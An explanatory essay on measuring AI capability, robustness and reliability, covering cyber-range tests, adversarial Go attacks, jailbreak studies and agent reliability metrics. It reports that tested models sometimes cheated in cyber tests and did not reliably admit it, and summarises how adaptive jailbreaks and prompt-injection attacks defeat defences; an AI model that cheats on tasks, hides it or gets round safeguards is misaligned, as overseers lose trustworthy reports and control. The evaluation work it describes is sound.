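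*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills, compares two OpenAI models in this way. On a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63 percent of attempts at easy challenges, 30 percent at medium ones and 39 percent at hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This could be chance, or difficulty for people may be a poor guide to difficulty for these models.

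Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". This is a looser standard than an average success rate, because a model that solved a challenge once in ten attempts would get full credit for it. The score therefore doesn't measure how consistently the model solves these challenges.

Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. Testers time human experts on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the model's "time horizon", the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 80 percent. A two-hour horizon means the model usually completes tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

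The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. Models released after February have exceeded the newer trend too.

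For these estimates, each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Such limits keep costs down but can also make a model seem less capable than it is. AISI has found that raising them changes how capable a model appears and how fast models appear to be improving.

### A hardened cyber range

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The average counts partial progress, so it is useful for comparing models that never finish, but the completion rate matters more for judging the risk of real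 attacks.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The second figure leaves out runs that did not finish, so it would overstate GPT-6 Astra's success rate if the model was struggling in those runs.

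GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI used for its February estimates. Under that limit, the model would very probably have failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks, did not rely on cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

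AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could also improve the results.

The result therefore shows that these models can take over a hardened network on their own when nobody is actively defending it. It doesn't show how likely they are to succeed against a company whose security staff are watching. Because of the configuration error, it is also weaker evidence of their ability to break in from outside than of what they can do once they reach the internal systems.

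### When a benchmark measures the ability it names

A benchmark measures an ability if having more of that ability is the main reason some systems score higher than others. It fails when a system can score well by other means. A target recogniser might learn that launchers usually stand on freshly cleared ground, and so score well on any test set where this remains true. Testers can check for this by painting the launchers out of the images. If the recogniser still reports launchers, it has learned to recognise cleared ground.

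A similar check works for general-purpose models. Testers can change the names and numbers in a mathematics problem without changing the reasoning it requires. If the score drops sharply, the model had probably memorised some of the original answers.

With agents, testers also have to read the records of what the agent did. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, meaning the model took actions outside the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

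Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and cheats in 14. If all 14 cheating runs were counted as successes, only 46 successes were legitimate. Excluding the cheating runs would then give a success rate of 46 out of 86, or 53 percent. If every attempt to cheat failed, all 60 successes were legitimate. The headline score is 60 percent in both cases, so testers have to find the cheating runs and decide how to count them.

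Low scores can mislead too. A model may fail because it ran out of tokens, lacked a tool it needed or misread an unclear instruction. To show that a model can't do something, a tester has to try hard to help it succeed, and even then the conclusion covers only the methods the tester tried.

Zero Energy meets these standards fairly well. AISI planted no weakness for the models to find, and because the range was new, the models are unlikely to have seen solutions to it in training. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range could separate a weaker model from a stronger one. Success rates no longer separate the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because both succeeded in every completed run. But GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

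## Robustness: whether performance holds under changed conditions and attack

A claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies the changes it covers. A recogniser can cope with haze, for example, but fail with a cheaper camera or against an enemy who has studied it. Testers could check a claim that gives the normal performance, the range of changes and the performance that remains, such as "With visibility down to two kilometres, the recogniser still finds at least 85 percent of launchers, compared with 90 percent in clear air."

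Standards bodies have moved a little way towards claims of this kind. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, point out that the ISO quality model for AI changed robustness from an "ability" to a "degree", which implies that it should be measured. Under another ISO document, a robust classifier should handle both familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones that are not significantly different. This sets a boundary but leaves open how much difference is significant.

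### Weather does not look for weaknesses

Some changes, such as snow, a new camera or a differently worded instruction, happen without anyone trying to make the system fail, while others are an opponent's attempt to make it fail. A German standard that Wang and colleagues discuss calls resistance to accidental changes "corruption robustness" and resistance to deliberate ones "adversarial robustness".

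Changed conditions and attack need different tests. Suppose one in every 10,000 small variations in a launcher's appearance makes a recogniser miss it. Variations caused by weather and dirt are not chosen to fool the recogniser, so they will rarely cause a miss. But an opponent with a copy of the recogniser can keep trying variations until one works, then paint it on a real launcher. Random guessing would give a 63 percent chance of finding a harmful variation within 10,000 tries and a 95 percent chance within 30,000, and a guided search could be much faster. Testers can therefore measure the effect of natural changes by sampling, but to find attacks they have to search as an opponent would.

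Natural changes are hard to sample. *Measuring Robustness*, a British defence training card produced with Dstl, advises developers to simulate rare events, degraded inputs and noise. Changing one condition at a time shows which one affects performance. The Air Force test could not show this because it changed several together. But some failures appear only when conditions are combined. Five kinds of weather, four terrains and three sensors make 60 combinations, so 100 images of each would mean 6,000 images. Adding digital fog to existing pictures takes less work than collecting new ones, but the results are useful only if digital fog hides the same details as real fog.

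Camouflage falls between the two kinds of change. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. An opponent applied the camouflage, but probably to hide from people, without studying the drone's software. An enemy who had studied the software might evade it more often. Matviyuk's figure is a practitioner's estimate, and outsiders have no test they can examine to check it.

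### Four measures and a foggy day

Testers commonly use four measures of robustness:

- Accuracy under shift is the share of correct answers in the changed conditions.
- The retention ratio is accuracy in the changed conditions divided by accuracy in normal ones.
- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the groups into which testers divide the data, such as types of weather or terrain.
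- Worst-case accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right under every change in an allowed set.

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two recognisers. Model A is 95 percent accurate in clear weather and 60 percent accurate in fog. Model B is 85 percent accurate in clear weather and 80 percent accurate in fog.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in clear weather | 95% | 85% |
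| Accuracy in fog | 60% | 80% |
| Retention ratio | 63% | 94% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Overall, with fog in 10% of cases | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Overall, with fog in 50% of cases | 77.5% | 82.5% |

If p is the share of cases with fog, model A's overall accuracy is 95 − 35p percent and model B's is 85 − 5p percent. They are equal when p is one third, where both models score about 83 percent. Model B is better overall when fog exceeds one third of cases, and model A is better below that.

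Model B scores higher on retention and worst-group accuracy no matter how rare fog is. Choosing by those measures makes sense if a failure in fog would be disastrous, or if the enemy can choose when to move. An enemy who knows that the buyer uses model A will wait for fog or make smoke, and weather records will then give a poor estimate of p.

The buyer could also use both models, with model A for clear weather and model B for fog. If a detector reliably identifies fog, the pair's overall accuracy is 95 − 15p percent, or 90 percent when fog makes up a third of cases. If the detector is wrong one time in ten, accuracy falls to about 89 percent, still better than either model alone.

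Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably takes many test examples from each group. If a model is truly 80 percent accurate in each of ten terrains, but a tester has only 20 images of each, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 65 percent by chance alone. If that score happens to be for forests, the tester may spend months trying to fix a weakness the model doesn't have.

A model's worst-case accuracy can be far below its accuracy under any single change. Suppose a tester applies five changes, such as glare and blur, to each of 100 images. The model gets 90 images right under each change, but the 10 it misses are different each time, so it gets only 50 right under all five. An attacker who can choose the change for each image can therefore reduce the model's accuracy to 50 percent.

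### Maven outside the desert

The accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, fell more steeply than model A's. In Bloomberg's 2024 figures, it was about 60 percent overall but below 30 percent in bad conditions, a retention ratio of less than half. The true ratio may be lower still, because the 60 percent presumably averages good conditions and bad. Human analysts scored 84 percent overall, but Air Force Times gives no score for them in the same bad conditions. People also struggle to see through snow, so these figures can't show whether the gap between analysts and Maven widened.

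A 2026 book about Maven by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson has similar numbers. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, the book describes models whose success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. That is a retention ratio of 43 percent. US forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so the Afghanistan rate is probably at least five years old, and neither set of figures should be treated as a description of Maven today.

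The review also mentions that the models had trouble in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find things. Retraining can evidently restore performance quickly when new images are available, but only after the first failures, and the next change may require another round.

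Manson also says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the Pentagon's autonomous drones. Developers adapted Maven's models to recognise Chinese warships from a drone, and the models sometimes did so. Putting the models on many different kinds of drone was very difficult, and the software arrived late. A model's retention ratio would not measure these problems.

### What a certificate covers

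Testing samples a few of the possible changes. A certificate of robustness is a mathematical proof that covers every change within a stated range. For an image x, a model f and a limit ε, it says:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and each pixel can change by up to two steps in either direction. Each pixel can then take five values, so there are 5 to the power of 10,000 possible images. Nobody could test them all, but a verification program can work with ranges of values instead of individual images.

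A tiny model might report a launcher when the score 2a − 3b is above zero, where a and b are two measurements from the image. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.6. If each measurement can then change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the smallest a and the largest b give the lowest possible score, 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. This is above zero, so no change within that range can make the model miss the launcher.

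In a real network, the verifier has to carry such ranges through many layers of calculation, and they usually widen as they go. It may end up unable to rule out a failure even if no harmful change exists. Wang and colleagues therefore describe formal verification as giving a lower bound on adversarial robustness, while attacks give an upper bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

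Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right. The verifier proves that 550 of these answers will stay right, and attacks make 200 others wrong. Worst-case accuracy then lies between 55 and 70 percent. The range comes from the remaining 150 images, which have neither a proof nor a known successful attack.

Another approach is statistical: if a tester applies 3,000 random changes to an image and sees no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such changes cause a failure. This is useful evidence of robustness to natural noise, but much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker, who needs only one harmful change and will not pick it at random.

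Even a full proof covers only the images that the verifier checked and the stated kind of change. A limit of two brightness steps per pixel excludes fog, a rotated camera and a bold pattern painted on a launcher, which all alter some pixels much more. The proof also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a recogniser can be certified on an image of a school bus that it mistakes for a launcher. Text has no obvious equivalent of a brightness step, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

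### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Where no proof is available, testers have to attack the system themselves. A sound adversarial evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. The testers state what the opponent knows and can spend. An opponent may have the model's parameters, may be able only to query the model, or may see only its final answers. The budget can be a number of attempts, an amount of computing, a sum of money or hours of expert time.
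2. They attack the system within those limits and record how often they succeed.
3. They tell the attacker about any defence and let it redesign the attack.
4. They report the most successful attack, along with the knowledge and budget behind it.

Developers are most tempted to skip the third step, because they can easily collect known attacks, add a defence that stops them and report a success rate near zero. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows how this can make a defence look stronger than it is in a test of privacy. The attacker tries to tell whether particular data went into training, and the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One defence, removing revealing tokens, cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker that adapted to the defence scored 0.694. Another defence reduced the best adaptive attack's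 score to about 0.591, but only by removing about 115,000 tokens.

The fourth step matters because an opponent who has tried several attacks will use the one that works best. If three attacks succeed 5, 10 and 80 percent of the time, their average success rate is 32 percent, but that opponent will succeed 80 percent of the time.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) is a good example of stating the terms of a robustness test. It tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. A separate model plays the attacker in 30 scenarios with a fixed budget, and the paper reports the attacker's best result across four families of attack. In one family, the attacker sees only ordinary answers and cannot easily tell whether it has succeeded, so the testers gave it a grader that checks. A real attacker would have to build that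 grader.

Testing a defence against attackers who know exactly how it works is mostly fair for a drone that an enemy can shoot down and take apart, or for a chatbot that anyone can question all day. It is less fair for a system that an enemy can approach only once, because few real attackers would have that knowledge. Testers can also report a separate result for each level of attacker knowledge, so that the buyer can choose the most plausible. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests published defences against attackers that know them, and sensibly presents the results as those of a harder test, not as corrections of the original papers.

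### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go shows most clearly that a system can be competent without being robust. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs have beaten top humans for years. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

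*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program trained only to beat KataGo. Its main strategy, the cyclic attack, is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and loses it. The attacking program won 97 percent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits, but it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack and, without a computer's help, convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

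Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether defences could protect Go programs from adversarial attacks. Go should be a favourable case because an opponent can make only legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and training a program to resist attacks need not make it worse at ordinary play.

The researchers let an attacker run KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters. The attacker learned by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of the defender. The researchers judged robustness by three standards: whether the defender avoids game-losing blunders that a human would not make, how much computing an attacker needs to beat it, and whether the defender can escape trouble by searching more.

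KataGo's developer had already tried one defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (at first 0.08 percent) started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, the attacker won 92 percent of games. The further training used 8 percent as much computing as the defence. They also found an unrelated attack, which they called the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

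As a second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved defender. The defender became good at beating every attacker it had met, but new attackers still found variants of the cyclic attack that looked almost the same to a human.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached top human level but had the same weakness.

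| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms-race defender | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Arms-race defender | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Arms-race defender | Final arms-race attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
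| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. Searching eight times as much cut the new attacker's win rate against the arms-race defender from 81 percent to 4 percent. But the final attacker from the arms race still won 42 percent of games against a defender that searched 16 times more than that, so the 4 percent alone does not show that the program is robust. That attacker had used about a quarter as much computing as the defender. Every defence failed by the human standard, since a novice can learn to avoid the trap.

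Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing in their arms race as defending against them. They also suggest that other ways of training game-playing programs might remove the weakness, so their results don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible.

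A later result looks better but comes from a much less demanding test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a network that mixes the two designs. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original cyclic attacker beat a conventional network about 70 percent of the time and ResTNet about 24 percent. Nobody retrained the attacker against ResTNet. KataGo's first defence had brought the same kind of score down to zero before a retrained attacker raised it again, so 24 percent is best read as an improvement against one known attack.

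KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a note from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network plays better and misreads complicated fights less often, which is evidence of competence. Tseng and colleagues ran their tests before this network existed, but they found that a transformer of a different design still had the weakness.

### Defences for language models

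Adaptive testing has produced much the same pattern in language models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted and used considerable resources, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

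Those were mostly individual defences, and a commercial system may combine several. AISI tests complete systems with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system they had tested. On requests about biological weapons, one system took an expert 10 minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Reporting only that both systems failed would hide this roughly fortyfold improvement.

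Newer models resist fixed attacks well. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and finds that both models resisted most attacks. They stopped almost all attacks that only disguise a request in a set way. Most of the successful attacks adjusted after each attempt.

Robustness can also be expressed as the cost of a successful attack. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the Go study, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a combination that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts that cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

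This is consistent with AISI's record of breaking every system it tested, because AISI tested earlier systems with skilled people who invented new attacks, while FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. It calls its ranking a floor and says that withstanding its attacks does not certify a model as secure. The $14,000 is therefore an estimate for one toolkit, and a clever attacker might pay less.

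An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as their quality. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, it was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 95 percent chance of breaking Gemini's safeguards at least once and a 51 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder than others and a company may ban a user who keeps trying. But a rate of 1.4 percent is reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts.

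More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

### A system that is equally poor everywhere

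A hypothetical model C that is 40 percent accurate in both clear weather and fog would have a retention ratio of 100 percent, compared with 94 percent for model B. One definition that Wang and colleagues cite measures robustness by the difference between a system's correctness with and without disturbances, which is zero for model C.

A program that answers "no launcher" to every image does even better. No change to the image can alter its answer, so it would be certified against any range of changes, and no attacker could make it perform worse than it already does.

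The definition is right to count systems like model C as robust, because model C's performance holds in fog, even though it is poor. But it would be a mistake to buy a system on its retention ratio alone, because model A loses more than a third of its accuracy in fog and is still right more often there than model C.

A contract can deal with this by setting a minimum accuracy for each condition instead of a maximum drop. If the minimum is 75 percent in both clear weather and fog, model B passes, and models A and C fail. A buyer who wants to know how predictable the system is can also ask for the ratio.

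### A system that stops when conditions change

Now suppose model A refuses to answer in fog. *Measuring Robustness* would count this in the model's favour, since it lists switching to a safe mode or handing over to a human operator among the things a robust system should be able to do. But the model has not maintained its performance, because it no longer recognises anything in fog.

Suppose a model is tested on 300 images, 100 of them foggy. If it answers every time, it gets 250 right and 50 wrong. If it refuses to answer when there is fog, it gets 190 right and 10 wrong. Its accuracy on the images it answers rises from 83 to 95 percent, but it answers only two thirds of all the images. Testers call that share coverage, and they should always report it beside the accuracy, because a model can improve its accuracy by refusing anything difficult.

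If analysts take the 100 foggy images and get 80 right, the system gets 270 right in total, more than model A could alone. If no analyst is free, it gets 190 right, and some of the launchers in the fog go unnoticed. The model is not robust to fog in either case, but the system of model and analysts can be, provided that analysts are available and have enough time. If an autopilot refused to act in a moving aircraft, something else would need to take over within seconds.

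An opponent can also exploit refusals. If smoke makes the recogniser stop giving answers, an enemy can cause this by lighting fires. In an adversarial evaluation, testers should therefore count a forced refusal as a successful attack whenever the mission needs an answer.

The same problem arises with language models, since one that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli argue in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that a model also fails when it refuses a legitimate request. Most people who ask for help with computer security are defenders, so refusing them all does harm too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, and includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Buyers still need to see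 the two rates separately, because a hospital that wants help with its network and a company running a public chatbot could reasonably prefer different models with the same combined score.

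## Consistency and confidence: whether failures can be predicted

Two systems can have the same average accuracy and still differ in how safely people can use them. Suppose agent A has an 80 percent chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task, while agent B always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. A tester who runs each task once will score both at about 80 percent. Running each task five times would reveal the difference, because only A's results would vary between runs of the same task.

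| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

If Agent A has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%, and its chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare agents using a measure called outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Testers average it over all the tasks.

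Agent A is the better choice when results are easy to check and a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer with good tests can run it on a bug until the tests pass, and five attempts will nearly always be enough. Agent B suits work in which mistakes are hard to undo, such as paying refunds, but only if its users can tell which tasks it will fail. Users can't list every task in advance, so they have to work out what the failures have in common. If agent B fails on every booking with more than two passengers, the airline can give those bookings to staff and leave the rest to the agent.

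Running agent A several times can also expose its mistakes. Its five results will disagree on about two thirds of tasks, and on yes-or-no questions a majority vote would be right 94 percent of the time. A vote doesn't help with agent B because it may give the same wrong answer five times, so agreement between its runs is no evidence that the answer is right.

### Three ways to check a confidence figure

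Most users see one answer, not five, and need a warning attached to that answer. Many systems supply a confidence figure, which testers can check with three measures:

- Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual success. Testers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
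- The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
- Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Testers pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

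The Air Force recogniser estimated its own accuracy at about 90 percent but was right about 25 percent of the time. If it assigned 90 percent confidence to every answer, its calibration error was 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Its squared error was 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, so its Brier score was 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.61. If it had assigned 25 percent to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.19.

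An analyst would then have known not to rely on it, but still could not have picked out the right answers. Two invented recognisers are also right 25 times in 100. The first reports 85 percent confidence on 20 answers, 17 of them right, and 10 percent on the other 80, 8 of them right. The second ranks its answers identically but reports 99 percent instead of 85, and 90 percent instead of 10.

| Confidence reported | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
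|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 85% or 10% | 0 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 99% or 90% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

All four recognisers have the same accuracy. The one that reports 85 or 10 percent is by far the most useful, because an analyst can act on the 20 confident answers and ignore the rest. The one that reports 99 or 90 percent has the same Brier score as the one that always reports 90, but developers could correct its two confidence levels. They would need labelled overhead images to find the right values. No such correction can help an analyst choose between answers that all have the same confidence.

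The Brier score is useful because developers can't improve it by inflating confidence. For a recogniser that always reports confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, the score equals p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. But the score combines calibration and discrimination, so testers should also report those separately.

### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt to measure these properties in AI agents. They studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and similar fields judge reliability, found four recurring dimensions, and turned them into twelve metrics.

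| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy retained when tools fail |
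| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy retained when data formats and names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy retained when users reword the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence separates successes from failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
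| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules are |

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, so a calibration score of 0.9 means a calibration error of 0.1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. The researchers leave safety out because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

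Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. They then ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, full of typos and abbreviations such as "latest census pls". They also made tools fail at random and changed date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

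Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Outcome consistency remained low, so agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They were much more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. On GAIA, their costs also varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attributed this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

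Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Reworded instructions lowered scores more, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to a different web search. The test of tool failures was probably easier than it looks. The researchers injected a fault into 20 percent of calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. If the software works that way, only about 2 percent of calls left the agent with a fault to handle.

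Calibration clearly improved, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they get wrong. Recent models also broke fewer rules.

### How small the gains are

Scores for individual models are more uneven than the overall trend. Princeton's results pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show a large improvement between OpenAI models released less than five months apart. Princeton's *Provider* page shows a less encouraging record for Google's models.

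| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
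| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Calibration error fell from 0.27 in GPT-5.2 to 0.11 in GPT-5.5. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy, consistency and calibration all improved, but discrimination fell on both benchmarks and is now close to chance. An airline could use Gemini 3.5 Flash's average confidence to roughly estimate its success rate, but the model's confidence on individual bookings would be little help in deciding which ones to check.

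Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, which tests open-ended research, against 0.89 on τ-bench, which tests customer service. Most of the difference is in consistency, so an agent that behaves predictably in customer service may not do so in open-ended research.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on how the two are scored. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A third of the reliability score comes from robustness, which has little room to rise because even the weakest agents score about 0.85 on it. The evidence for low consistency and uneven discrimination is stronger than the evidence for any particular gap between the trends in accuracy and reliability.

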